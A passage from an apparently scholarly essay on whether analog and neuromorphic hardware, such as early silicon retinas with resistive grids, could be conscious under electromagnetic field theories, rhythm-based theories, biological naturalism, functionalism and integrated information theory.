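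These weaknesses matter because, according to the 2026 review *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, current support for field theories comes largely from how naturally fields fit the unity of experience. Another 2026 review, *Consciousness in the Brain*, calls field theories speculative and rates their direct experimental support as substantially weaker than that of the main neuroscientific theories. Hunt and MacIver are more optimistic and think field approaches are moving from the margins into the mainstream. The ephaptic experiments they rely on make it more likely that fields influence neurons, but do not show whether those fields are conscious.

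### A computer with a field layer

McFadden's 2025 paper sketches a three-layer machine that would copy his loop. The first layer is conventional digital hardware, which runs logic gates and neural networks and also generates electromagnetic fields. In the second layer, those fields combine inside resonators, waveguides and materials engineered to steer them. In the third, the combined field alters the behaviour of the logic gates, for example through transistors that respond to the field around them. As a precedent, McFadden cites an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used 5,000 generations of artificial evolution to configure a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. The finished circuit failed without certain cells that were not wired to the rest, probably because those cells acted through electromagnetic coupling.

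McFadden calls the architecture "very sketchy". Outside interference could corrupt the field layer, so it would need shielding and error correction. There is also no established way to train a computer that works through fields.

A less obvious problem is that the middle layer would work differently from a brain. McFadden describes the processing in both as wave interference. But a 40-hertz electromagnetic wave is 7,500 kilometres long in empty space and still about 900 metres long in brain tissue, which is far too long to produce interference patterns inside a head like those in a waveguide. Waveguides small enough for a circuit board need frequencies of billions of hertz. In the brain, the fields of different neurons simply add. A linear resistive grid also adds weighted inputs. In both the brain and the chip, anything beyond addition has to happen in the elements that read the sum.

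In 2002 McFadden proposed an experiment that would separate the field from the circuitry. Computer X generates a field carrying complex information, which computer Y reads and acts on. His theory predicts that Y would be conscious and X would not. The prediction is definite, but testing it would require an independent way to detect consciousness in Y.

### What Percy and colleagues ask of a machine

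Percy and colleagues collected 21 field theories and scored how detailed each one's answers were to seven questions, including what the minimum condition for experience is, where one experience ends and another begins, and what a conscious entity can cause. Scores ranged from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for experimentally validated accounts. No theory scored 5 on any question, and only Pockett's account of how information passes from unconscious to conscious scored 4.

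They use McFadden's theory to derive two conditions that an engineer could measure. Bare awareness requires a field that encodes complex information. Consciousness in McFadden's fuller sense also requires the field to be strong enough to influence the system, which in the brain means about 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre.

They warn against simply looking for devices that exceed this figure. It is the strength at which a field can affect neurons in the human brain, so it has no special significance for other systems. For a machine, they recommend listing every component that influences the output and every field in the system, then checking whether any field affects any component. They also treat a field's influence as a matter of degree. A field that can trigger a single neuron already at its threshold, but has no effect on billions of others, has very little influence.

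The complexity condition is harder to apply because McFadden hasn't chosen a measure. Percy and colleagues suggest several, such as how varied the field is across space, how unpredictable it is over time, or how rich it is in frequencies. A frozen image of a forest would score well on variation across space but zero on unpredictability over time.

Chips are easier to examine than brains in one respect, because their designers know the layout and simulation software can calculate the complete field from it. However, Percy and colleagues don't assess particular vision chips, so applying their conditions to one takes some inference.

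### Field strength in the first silicon retina

Neighbouring pixels on Mead and Mahowald's 1988 chip are about 0.1 millimetres apart. Mahowald recorded a change of roughly 100 millivolts in a pixel's output when an edge crossed it. If neighbouring pixels differ by that amount, the nominal field between them is 1,000 millivolts per millimetre, which is at least 250 times McFadden's figure.

The calculation overestimates the voltage gradient in the grid, because it uses the voltages that Mahowald plotted, which an amplifier outside the chip produced from each pixel's output current. With a space constant of 5 nodes and a 100-millivolt step between the receptors on either side of an edge, the two grid nodes nearest the edge differ by about 10 millivolts, which is still 100 millivolts per millimetre. The table compares these values with others, using round figures for the dimensions.

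| Place | Voltage difference | Distance | Field (mV/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, at McFadden's threshold | 0.2–0.4 mV | 0.1 mm | 2–4 |
| From end to end of an AA battery | 1.5 V | 50 mm | 30 |
| Grid nodes on either side of an edge | 10 mV | 0.1 mm | 100 |
| Pixel outputs on either side of an edge | 100 mV | 0.1 mm | 1,000 |
| Grid wire to the chip's metal covering | 2.5 V | 1 µm | 2.5 million |
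| Gate insulation in a recent digital transistor | 0.7 V | 2 nm | 350 million |

A battery in a drawer meets the threshold, and an ordinary processor exceeds it by a far wider margin than the retina. Pockett's minimum is just as easy to meet. If it is spread evenly from 1 to 100 hertz, it corresponds to a typical voltage of about 70 microvolts, and the chip's signals are hundreds of times larger whenever the scene changes at those rates. Field strength alone therefore can't distinguish a resistive grid from any other electrical device, which supports Percy and colleagues' decision to interpret the threshold functionally.

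### Where the chip's field lies

The nominal field also differs from the actual field inside the chip, where the voltage does not change smoothly from one grid node to the next. A metal wire has nearly the same voltage all along its length, so almost the entire difference between two nodes falls across the transistors that join them. If those transistors are 10 micrometres long in total, a 10-millivolt difference produces a field of 1,000 millivolts per millimetre inside them and almost none in the wires.

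The strongest fields in the grid are vertical. The silicon beneath each wire stays at a fixed voltage. Above the circuitry, Mahowald put a solid metal sheet with openings over the photoreceptors. It protected the circuits from stray charge carriers and distributed the ground connection to the pixels. Since the sheet is grounded, it must also act as an electrical screen, although that wasn't its stated purpose.

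Most of the field from a wire ends on the nearest conductor, which here is a micrometre or so away, while the next pixel is about 100 micrometres away. Between two grounded sheets, the voltage from a small charge falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each sideways distance equal to a third of the gap. If the gap is 3 micrometres, no measurable voltage remains at the neighbouring pixel. Some of the field can bulge out through the openings, but only about as far as each opening is wide.

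By this estimate, the chip's electric field consists of thousands of small, nearly separate regions. A probe held above the chip would pick up very little of the averaged image. The averaging still works because the signal passes from pixel to pixel as current through the transistors and doesn't need a field that spans the space between pixels. The equivalent in a brain would be neurons that kept influencing each other after each one had been wrapped in grounded foil.

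### Whether current in a conductor counts as influence by a field

A field theorist might object that the current is itself a field effect, since current flows through a resistor only where an electric field drives it. McFadden (2002) goes further. Electrons drift along a wire at about a millimetre a second, while the signal travels at nearly the speed of light, so he concludes that an electromagnetic wave carries the signal and the electrons merely guide it. In *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, Kitchener and Hales (2022) go further still, applying Hales's description of the brain as an electromagnetic field object to chemical reactions, other organs and even rocks.

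On that reading, the resistive grid certainly influences its pixels through a field. But every wire in a laptop and every synapse in the brain also exerts influence through a field, so this doesn't distinguish conscious systems from others. Kitchener and Hales accept that physics has not yet explained which field patterns produce experience. McFadden denies that digital computers are conscious, so he must have a narrower kind of influence in mind.

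A field theorist can't exclude the grid just because its signals pass through a conductor. The fluid around neurons is also a conductor, and the extracellular field accompanies the current in it. A better distinction is whether the effect depends on the physical positions of the parts. A resistive grid's averages depend only on its pattern of connections, so an engineer could rearrange the pixels and keep the same averages, even though the field in the chip would have a different shape. If a surgeon could rearrange neurons in the same way and preserve all their synapses, the field would act on different cells.

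The amplifier in each pixel reads the grid through the gate of a field-effect transistor, so called because the field across a thin layer of insulation under the gate controls it. A field therefore affects a functional component, so the chip passes the test that Percy and colleagues propose, as does every digital chip. Yet they conclude that McFadden's theory rules out complex consciousness in modern digital computers, where designers damp or shield the fields. The most likely explanation is that they mean only fields that reach from one component to another, not those confined within a single device, in which case the first silicon retina fails the test.

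### A map of voltages and a field

Because the pixels are arranged like the image, a plot of the grid's voltages looks like a slightly blurred copy of the scene. The plot is a map, a list of values with a position attached to each, and not the chip's electromagnetic field. Storing the same values in a computer's memory would give the same map, but the fields in the memory chip would look nothing like it.

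The same applies to a grid that represents a brain's field instead of an image. If a designer flattened the three-dimensional lattice described earlier onto a chip, its node voltages could still represent the brain's field accurately, but the electric field in the silicon would have a different shape and scale, with abrupt steps at every transistor. Accurate voltages would therefore not be enough for a theorist who thinks consciousness requires the brain's field itself.

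The disagreement is clearer in a thought experiment. Doctors cancel the field in a patient's brain, use a grid to compute from moment to moment how the field would have affected each neuron, and deliver exactly those effects through electrodes. Every neuron fires as before, and the patient describes a rich and unified experience in the same words. If experience is identical with the field, the patient has lost it or had it replaced, and hasn't noticed. This would be especially awkward for McFadden, who holds that the field's influence causes people to talk about their experience. He could reply that the electrodes create a new field that also counts as experience, but he would then have to explain what the two fields have in common.

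### Likely verdicts

McFadden would probably grant the first silicon retina at most field awareness. Its grid contains a blurred image, and the averages do reach the chip's output, but the grid doesn't act back on the receptors, and the fields of different pixels hardly overlap. He denies that radio and television signals are conscious because they communicate only what someone has encoded in them and "have nothing else to say", and the same is true of a blurred picture.

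Mahowald's second retina would be a harder case for him, because its grid does act back on the receptors. It does so through a capacitor, whose two plates affect each other through the electric field in the insulation between them. Whether this complete loop with a field in it counts depends on things his theory doesn't specify, such as how far the field has to extend, how strong its influence must be, and how to measure the complexity of what it carries.

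Neither chip would have the unity that McFadden wants. In a grid like the first retina's, with a space constant of 5 nodes, a 100-millivolt signal at one pixel raises the voltage on the far side of the chip by only tens of nanovolts, thousands of times less than the thermal noise at each node. A longer space constant would connect the two sides but also blur the image. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes the field view as open to complex consciousness in machines, provided that local fields connect and keep distinct contents. In a passive grid, strengthening the connection makes the contents less distinct.

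The chip would probably also fail the requirements of two other theories in Percy and colleagues' comparison. Alexander and Andrew Fingelkurts look for groups of neurons whose fields start and stop together in stable segments, and the retina's passive grid has no activity of its own to organize this way. Joachim Keppler's theory requires a quantum system that resonates with the electromagnetic field of empty space, and nobody has deliberately built one into a vision chip.

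A topological theory would require field structures that support the computation, shape its results and are available to the system's own control loops. Percy and colleagues expect that present-day analog and neuromorphic computers don't meet these requirements. In the first retina, the field between pixels could change shape without changing the output, so its topology can't be shaping the results. A topological theory also still needs an account of which structures matter and how they correspond to particular experiences.

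Pockett expects any field with the right shape to be conscious, whether tissue or hardware produces it and whether or not it controls anything. Her theory leaves more room for conscious machines than McFadden's, but it would exclude a resistive grid, because the grid is flat and the pattern she describes runs through the depth of the cortex. She suggests producing the pattern by rebuilding the brain's anatomy in silicon, or by crossing several beams of radiation so that they form it at a distance. The second method could presumably create an experience in an empty room, where there would be no neurons to report it.

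Pockett's theory doesn't settle how exact the copy has to be. The chip has layers of a sort, with the silicon at one voltage, the grid at another and the metal covering at ground, all within a few micrometres. They don't form her pattern, but a designer could add layers and choose their voltages so that they did. The copy would be about a thousand times thinner than the cortex, and she gives no rule for deciding whether a pattern that small is still the same one.

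## Views that tie consciousness to large-scale neural dynamics

A theory can give large-scale electrical activity a role in consciousness without identifying experience with an electromagnetic field. In such theories, what the cells do together matters more than the shape of the field in the surrounding fluid. For example, it matters whether the cells share a rhythm and whether that rhythm affects the signals passing between them. A chip would therefore need the right kind of activity rather than a copy of the brain's field, and the resistive grid in the early silicon retinas generates no activity of its own.

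### Cell-to-cell signals and diffuse rhythms

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) writes in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons, mostly across synapses. They also take part in slower, more diffuse rhythms, which show up in an EEG and come largely from ions crossing cell membranes in amounts too small to cause a spike. The rhythms and spikes influence each other, but they are distinct activities rather than one process described at two scales. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination is "pivotal to the biology of felt experience".

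He calls the view "neural dynamics of subjectivity". Its second part concerns point of view. An animal senses its surroundings, acts on them and links the two, and he thinks this partly explains experience. Rhythmic activity in a dish would lack such a point of view.

He links rhythms to experience partly because he sees a similarity in their structure. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, along with background sounds, posture, mood and energy level. If the brain has large patterns of activity that many influences modify at once, its activity resembles experience in combining many elements. The resemblance is suggestive, but he also needs experiments, because unconscious systems such as the weather also respond to many simultaneous influences.

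### The evidence from flies

The experiments he relies on come from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies, whose brains have about 200,000 neurons. In the first, which van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan published in 2003, a shape moved through a fly's visual field while electrodes recorded its brain. The shape produced a slow wave and a faster response between 20 and 30 hertz, in the beta range. Reward changed the beta response but not the slow wave. The beta response depended on the object's shape but not on its brightness relative to the background, while the slow wave depended on relative brightness but not on shape. In a sleep-like state, the beta response shrank but the slow wave did not. The beta response therefore seems to accompany attention to an object, not simply light reaching the eye.

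In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity reflects the flicker rate of the object it is attending to, so the experimenters could tell which object that was. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The experimenters paired the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain. The flies then attended to the smaller object more often, and their own beta rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

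Grabowska and colleagues changed the reward and found that the rhythm changed in response. Godfrey-Smith (2026) acknowledges in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* that changing the rhythm and finding a change in attention would have been stronger evidence. He cites work on people that comes closer. They did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made a particular slow oscillation more synchronized, although better memory does not show that their experience changed.

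Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute the role of rhythms. Many regard them as by-products, like the hum of an old computer. Others think that rhythms keep activity under control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels. Physical oscillators, even pendulum clocks, easily fall into step, so synchrony alone is weak evidence of a function. Jellyfish-like animals, which have no brain and probably no experience, also have simple rhythms. The philosopher Ned Block raised another objection with him. Electric lights expose people to flicker at many frequencies, so if rhythms mattered a great deal, flicker should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith answers only that this is a good question.

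### Modelling a rhythm and having one

A program can calculate how a brain's rhythms would develop. The numbers in memory represent an oscillation, but nothing in the machine has to oscillate in that way. In a brain, charged particles flow back and forth across billions of membranes, and this flow interacts with the firing of the cells. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks adding rhythms to a program would not be enough for consciousness.

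An ordinary processor has one rhythm that spans the whole chip, a clock that switches billions of times a second and sets the timing of nearly every operation. But the calculation does not normally alter the clock. The electrolyte arrays described earlier had the same limitation when a signal generator supplied their oscillation.

Godfrey-Smith does not rule out an artificial system with the right kind of rhythms, though he knows of no hardware that has them. He says the sizes and shapes of the system's parts would have to affect how it maintained its rhythms, and the nodes of its signalling network would need something resembling cell membranes. Such a system might not be fully alive. An engineer could check at least some of these conditions with a probe, because they concern what the hardware does.

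### What a resistive grid would need in order to oscillate

A resistive grid does better than a simulation in one respect, because its voltages really do change continuously. But when its inputs hold still, a striped pattern left over from an earlier input simply fades as

exp[−(1 + L²k²)·t/τ]

The exponent is a real negative number for every pattern, so each pattern decays without oscillating. Capacitors can store energy, but the resistors only turn it into heat, and nothing in a passive grid replaces it.

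A grid can still follow an external rhythm. With the time constant of 10 microseconds used earlier, its response to a uniform 25-hertz flicker lags by about 10 microseconds in a 40-millisecond cycle, so in effect it passes the rhythm on unchanged. The brain's rhythms depend on its cells, and the fluid around them has no rhythm of its own either, so the grid is a fair imitation of that fluid.

To oscillate, a grid needs active elements that draw on a power supply. A simple version adds two currents at each node. One pushes the voltage farther from rest, in proportion to how far it has already moved, with strength A. The other, W, builds up more slowly and pulls it back. Measuring voltages from rest, and taking a pattern of stripes, the equations are

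C·dV/dt = [A − G(1 + L²k²)]·V − W

τ_W·dW/dt = B·V − W

Here B sets the strength of the slow current and τ_W sets its delay. If B is large enough to bring the voltage back, the pattern begins to oscillate once

A > G(1 + L²k²) + C/τ_W

In a real circuit, saturation of the amplifiers would then limit the size of the swings.

The lateral resistors affect the threshold only through L²k², which is zero when all the node voltages rise and fall together, so the easiest rhythm to start is one that the whole grid shares. With L = 5, the threshold for stripes that repeat every 31 nodes is higher by about G. A designer could set A between the two thresholds so that broad patterns oscillate and fine ones die out. The lateral resistors, which compute a local average in a passive grid, would therefore favour large-scale synchrony in an active one.

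Running the grid at brain-like frequencies would be difficult but possible. At 25 hertz, a node with a capacitance of 0.1 picofarad needs conductances of only tens of picosiemens, hundreds of times smaller than the leak used earlier. The bias currents would be a few picoamperes, near the bottom of the subthreshold range. Larger capacitors would help but take up more chip area. Mismatch between transistors would also give each node a slightly different natural frequency, so the lateral coupling would have to be strong enough to synchronize them.

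Such a grid would go some way towards meeting Godfrey-Smith's hardware conditions. Each node stores charge across an insulator and leaks it through transistors, much as a cell membrane stores charge and releases it through channels. He does not say whether this electrical similarity is close enough. The condition on size and shape is harder to judge. The grid's outline determines which striped patterns fit into it, and longer wires add capacitance, which changes the frequency. But an engineer could fold the grid into a different physical shape, correct for the extra capacitance and keep the same rhythms.

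The grid would also need to interact with a signalling network. Silicon neurons could inject current into the grid when they fired, and fire more readily when its voltage rose, so that their spikes and the grid's rhythm influenced each other. Zaghloul and Boahen's silicon retina came close to this by accident when cross-talk made its ganglion cells fire in synchrony. Even a chip designed to do this would still need senses and a body to control before it could have a point of view.

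### Biological computationalism

Some theorists think consciousness requires more than a real rhythm. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a view they call biological computationalism, which holds that brains compute, but not in the way digital computers do. *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Milinkovic, 2026) describes three properties of biological computation. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous processes such as voltages and chemical gradients shape each other. Its scales are inseparable, so no level separates the algorithm from the hardware that runs it. It is also metabolically grounded, meaning that limits on energy determine what the brain can compute and how.

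Analog hardware fits the first property best. In their talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru give the example of neurons that never spike and instead signal through smoothly varying voltages. Such signals can carry more information per second than spikes while using less energy. The silicon retina's grid represents horizontal cells, which are neurons of this kind. Milinkovic and Aru also count electric fields as part of the brain's continuous computation. A grid with spiking neurons attached would therefore be hybrid in a straightforward sense.

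A passive grid fails on scales, and more completely than one might expect of an analog device. Add up the currents at all its nodes. Every lateral current leaves one node and enters another, so they cancel, and for identical leaks and capacitances the average voltage obeys

τ·dV̄/dt = V̄_in − V̄

where the bars mark averages over the whole grid. Anyone who knows the average input can predict the average voltage without knowing anything about individual pixels. The large scale is as independent of the small scale as a program is of the transistors that run it.

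Nonlinear elements break this independence. Leak amplifiers that saturate as described earlier pass about 30% more total current when every node is 50 millivolts away from its input than when half the nodes are 100 millivolts away and the rest match their inputs, although the average difference is the same. How the average changes therefore depends on how the differences are distributed across the nodes as well as on its current value. An active grid needs saturation to limit its swings, so it would have some coupling across scales even if its designer didn't want any.

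Milinkovic and Aru probably mean something much deeper, since a brain's activity also changes its components. For example, some neurons adjust their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, which limits the energy each spike uses. A chip's transistors don't change after manufacture. Boahen and Andreou's retina does something slightly similar to a brain, in that its horizontal cells change the coupling between cones, but the circuit's design fixes the range of possible changes.

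Milinkovic and colleagues have tried to measure how strongly the brain's scales depend on each other. According to the talk, this dependence is stronger in wakefulness than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine does not simply reduce it. The dependence is also weaker in REM sleep, when people often dream vividly, so the measure does not simply track the presence of experience.

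The metabolic condition is the hardest for a chip to meet. Mead turned to analog circuits to save energy, but that constraint affected only the design. While the chip is running, the power supply gives each pixel all the energy it draws, so no pixel has to change its behaviour because energy is short. Milinkovic allows that other energetic constraints might replace metabolism. A modest start would be a node that draws on a small local store of charge and becomes less active as the store runs down.

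Milinkovic and Aru present the three properties as an incomplete list and as necessary at best, so a machine with all three might still not be conscious. They suggest that suitable hardware might be neuromorphic, fluid-based or field-based, but say that how to build it is an open question.

### Biological naturalism

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, goes further and suspects that only living things can be conscious. Seth defines biological naturalism this way in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The view does not imply that all living things are conscious, or that life must be based on carbon.

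On the theory Seth favours, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions, and what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. Some of the signals come from inside the body. The brain predicts these mainly to control things like heart rate and blood oxygen, and he thinks emotion and mood are what such predictions feel like. Every cell also has to regulate itself, and it keeps itself going by continually rebuilding its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. He concludes that the processes behind experience are continuous with those that keep an organism alive.

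The weak step in Seth's argument is the one from regulation to life. He accepts that a robot that has to manage its battery and temperature also regulates itself, though it doesn't rebuild its parts. He therefore needs a reason why rebuilding in particular matters to experience, and he admits that his case is not watertight. He is right that every system people agree is conscious is alive, but those systems also all evolved and have nervous systems, so the observation doesn't show that life is what matters.

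Seth's position on neuromorphic hardware depends on which version of the view is right. If consciousness is a kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out, neuromorphic chips might be among them. If it instead depends on continuous processes, fields or fine timing that are not computation, a chip would have to reproduce those properties physically, and an active grid could be part of the attempt. In the version Seth leans towards, a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. A resistive grid does not make or repair itself, so it would not qualify even if it oscillated. In a more recent essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth still allows that analog or neuromorphic technologies "might yet" succeed where digital computers fail.

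Seth also points out that analog hardware ties a function more closely to its material. In a subthreshold grid, for example, the space constant depends on the thermal voltage, which rises with temperature. Warming the chip by ten degrees would shorten a space constant of 5 nodes to about 4.7. Seth recalls that some of the chip configurations Adrian Thompson evolved depended on where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others on room temperature. Thompson tried to reduce the dependence on temperature by evolving chips in refrigerators set to different temperatures. Those configurations meet the condition on physical layout better than a resistive grid does, but nobody takes this as a sign that they were conscious.

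### The replacement argument

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. The best-known argument for this is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a system's functional organization by its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. He argues that any two systems with the same organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences.

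Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of a person's brain would have no experience. If the person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If it faded, the person would at some stage see a dull pink but sincerely report a vivid red, because the organization that produces the report would not have changed. They would be rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything they experience, which Chalmers also considers implausible. He concludes that experience stays the same throughout.

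The argument allows for neurons to interact in ways other than through synapses. Chalmers says that if glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, they count as components and need replacing too. The same reasoning would apply to the conducting fluid. A three-dimensional resistive lattice that carried the right influences between the artificial neurons would then preserve the relevant organization, even though its field had a different shape.

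Godfrey-Smith objects that no replacement made of different hardware behaves exactly as the original cell did. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronized. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and small differences accumulate as more cells are replaced. By the end, the system differs in both its internal workings and its behavior, so experience could have changed too.

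Chalmers has a good answer to part of this. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron might have fired a millisecond late anyway. A replacement only has to stay within the range of what the neuron could have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change every time they operate, so comparing single responses misses how differences build up over time. That is a fair point about long-term behaviour, but it gives no reason to think the differences would remove experience rather than just alter its course, as an extra cup of coffee might. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his objection only reopens the question of whether biological details matter.

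Others object to different parts of the argument. Block thinks it begs the question, because someone who believes that consciousness depends on biology already expects experience to change while behaviour stays the same. Mogensen's objection, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies partly on the idea that consciousness has vague boundaries. Mogensen also notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells could have the right organization, in which case the principle would be true but of no use to a chip designer. On the other side, *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that a physical difference between a process and its substitute does not show that biology is necessary, since the two may still perform similar functions.

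For a resistive grid, the disagreement is about which differences from the brain's fluid matter. The lattice described earlier has an error of about 8% at one node spacing and delays of a few microseconds. If a rhythm can tolerate errors of that size, the lattice is a good replacement for the fluid by Godfrey-Smith's own standards, provided that the cells attached to it really oscillate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises the similar question of whether analog processing in general is essential or is only the brain's way of doing something a digital system could also do. If it is essential, consciousness is ruled out in digital computers but remains possible in neuromorphic ones.

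### The neuromorphic twin

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, argue that engineers are steadily removing the differences between computers and brains that critics cite against machine consciousness. Critics say that computers are made of the wrong material, separate memory from processing and represent information digitally. Neuromorphic chips already combine memory and processing, and more and more of their circuitry is analog. Flexible carbon-based electronics may eventually imitate neurons so well that it would be hard to object in principle.

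They replace the usual thought experiment with one they consider closer to real engineering. A baby is born with a disease that damages the cortex and impairs movement and speech. Surgeons implant a soft neuromorphic chip whose artificial synapses change with experience. The chip receives signals from the skin, muscles, eyes and ears, and learns alongside the child to produce the movements and words the child intends. It also adjusts its energy supply to the child's blood sugar. After many years and many patients, engineers copy what such chips have learned and build a complete artificial brain for a robot. If each part helped produce experience in a patient, they see no reason why the whole should not produce it in the robot.

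This approach does not require an exact copy of any neuron, because the chip's role develops over time. But it assumes that the implant takes part in the child's experience. An implant could restore speech without doing so, just as a pacemaker keeps a heart beating in time without being made of heart muscle. The child's report would not be conclusive evidence that the implant takes part, since the chip helps to produce that report.

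Benitez and colleagues say that neuromorphic engineers have so far concentrated on analog computation and the exchange of spikes, so their progress has mostly concerned one of Godfrey-Smith's two kinds of activity. Producing shared rhythms that spread through a medium and act back on the neurons is a separate engineering problem, and an active grid is one possible approach. Existing silicon neurons can run orders of magnitude faster than living ones, so any rhythms they produced might have very different frequencies.

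The copying step also makes it harder to argue that analog hardware would satisfy Seth or Milinkovic and Aru. If engineers can store what one chip has learned in a database and load it into another, they have separated the software from the hardware. With analog transistors the transfer would be imperfect, because each chip learns to work around its own mismatched parts. The new chip would have to relearn some settings, and the more it relearned, the less of the robot's brain would come from the patients.

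## Integrated information theory and physical lattices

According to integrated information theory (IIT), loading one chip's learned settings into another preserves consciousness only if the second chip's parts affect one another in the right way. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created the theory, thinks every experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. He starts from these properties and looks for physical systems whose causes and effects share them.

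*Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes a system's causal power entirely by a table of probabilities. To make the table, a researcher divides the system into units and finds how likely each next state is, given each present state. The table leaves out what the units are made of and what they were built to do.

### What Φ measures

The theory's best-known quantity, Φ (phi), is roughly the information in a whole system beyond what its parts contain separately. Its definition has changed several times.

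In a simple example, two switches update once a second, each copying the other's last setting. If the first starts at a fixed setting and the second is set at random, the first switch's next setting will be random too, which is one bit of influence. The same happens in the other direction, so the total is two bits. If each switch kept its own setting instead, the total would be zero. A system's integration is limited by the cut that removes the least influence. If four switches swap settings in two separate pairs, each pair scores two bits, but the four together score zero because a cut between the pairs removes no influence.

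The current version of the theory uses a measure called φ_s to identify which set of units is conscious. A set qualifies only if its φ_s is higher than that of every set that overlaps it. Φ is then the sum of the contributions of all the groups of units within that set and of the overlaps between them. Influence must also run both ways, so a purely one-way network scores zero.

A laptop could simulate the two swapping switches perfectly, but the memory cells representing them don't act on each other directly. They change only when a processor reads and rewrites them. Tononi and Boly cite a proof that a simple computer simulating an even simpler set of logic gates breaks up into many small modules with trivial values of Φ, which stay largely the same whatever it simulates. Their view doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, since a machine made of non-organic parts could be conscious if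 its physical organization were right.

### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out the best-known objection in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He described a system that takes the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates its values at a series of points. Every value depends on every coefficient, so any division of the system into two parts loses a lot of information. In a slightly modified version, Φ equals half the information the system holds. With about 10¹⁴ elements, its Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, even though the system does little more than the error-correcting code in a DVD player.

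Aaronson thinks his objection to integrated information theory holds even though a real circuit can't connect every element to every other. He gives the example of expander graphs, networks in which each gate connects to only a few others but every group of gates has many connections leading out of it. The gates could all be XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. He is completely confident that such a network is not conscious.

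In reply to Scott Aaronson's criticism of integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi argued that even a plain two-dimensional grid of XOR gates would be conscious. Cutting a square grid of a million gates in half severs about 1,000 connections, while cutting a row of a million severs one. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson estimates that Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, grows as the square root of the number of gates in a square grid but stays tiny in a row of any length.

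Tononi's positive argument starts from a person looking at a blank screen. The viewer is aware at once of many locations, which of them are close together, and which lie to the left or right of others. Tononi argues that something physical must account for these relationships, and proposes that a grid does. Aaronson objects that the fact that seeing a wall feels like something doesn't mean that being a wall does. He also asks why the same reasoning would not make a row of gates conscious, since the points on a rope are ordered too.

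Tononi and Aaronson disagree mainly about whether intuition can count against a theory. Tononi compares Aaronson's confidence about grids to the old confidence that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answers that a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice is broken, whatever theory lies behind it. He also finds Tononi inconsistent, because Tononi counts it in IIT's favour that the cerebellum has poor lateral connections and seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, even though nobody knows that the cerebellum has no experience of its own.

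Aaronson is right about that, but the cerebellum still supports a narrower claim. People who lose it report much the same experiences as before, so IIT correctly locates their consciousness outside the cerebellum. A grid of XOR gates can't provide comparable reports, so applying the theory to one means extrapolating from evidence about brains.

The meaning of a high Φ is also unclear. Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that a simple grid with ten times a brain's Φ should have ten times as much consciousness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, suggest replacing the single number with several quantities, so that a high Φ would not simply mean "more conscious". A grid might then have an elaborate experience of empty space and nothing else. This is less absurd than a grid having a richer mental life than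 a person, but Aaronson would presumably reject it too.

### Why space might feel extended

The argument about the blank screen later became a detailed model. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) begin with what a person can notice about a plain expanse such as the night sky. They call any part of it, large or small, a "spot". Each spot overlaps itself, and it includes smaller spots or lies within larger ones. Where two spots partly overlap, the shared area is also a spot, and the two together form a larger one. They argue that these relations make space feel extended. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), space would feel fragmented if overlapping spots did not merge into larger ones.

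To see whether a physical network could have the same structure, they simulated a row of eight units, each either on or off. Each unit acted strongly on itself and a quarter as strongly on its immediate neighbours. By their formula, a unit that is on has an 80% chance of staying on if its neighbours are off and a 97% chance if both are on. For each of the 255 possible groups of units, they then tested whether cutting the group's connections changed what it implied about the row's past and future states.

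In 133 groups, every possible cut lost information. The same number of groups have no gap wider than one unit, which makes sense because two units on either side of a third both act on it. These groups overlap much as spots do. For example, units 3 to 5 and units 4 to 6 share units 4 and 5 and merge into units 3 to 6. Of the 133 groups, 117 had all the relations needed for extendedness. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections, every possible cut lost information in 153 groups, but none had all the relations.

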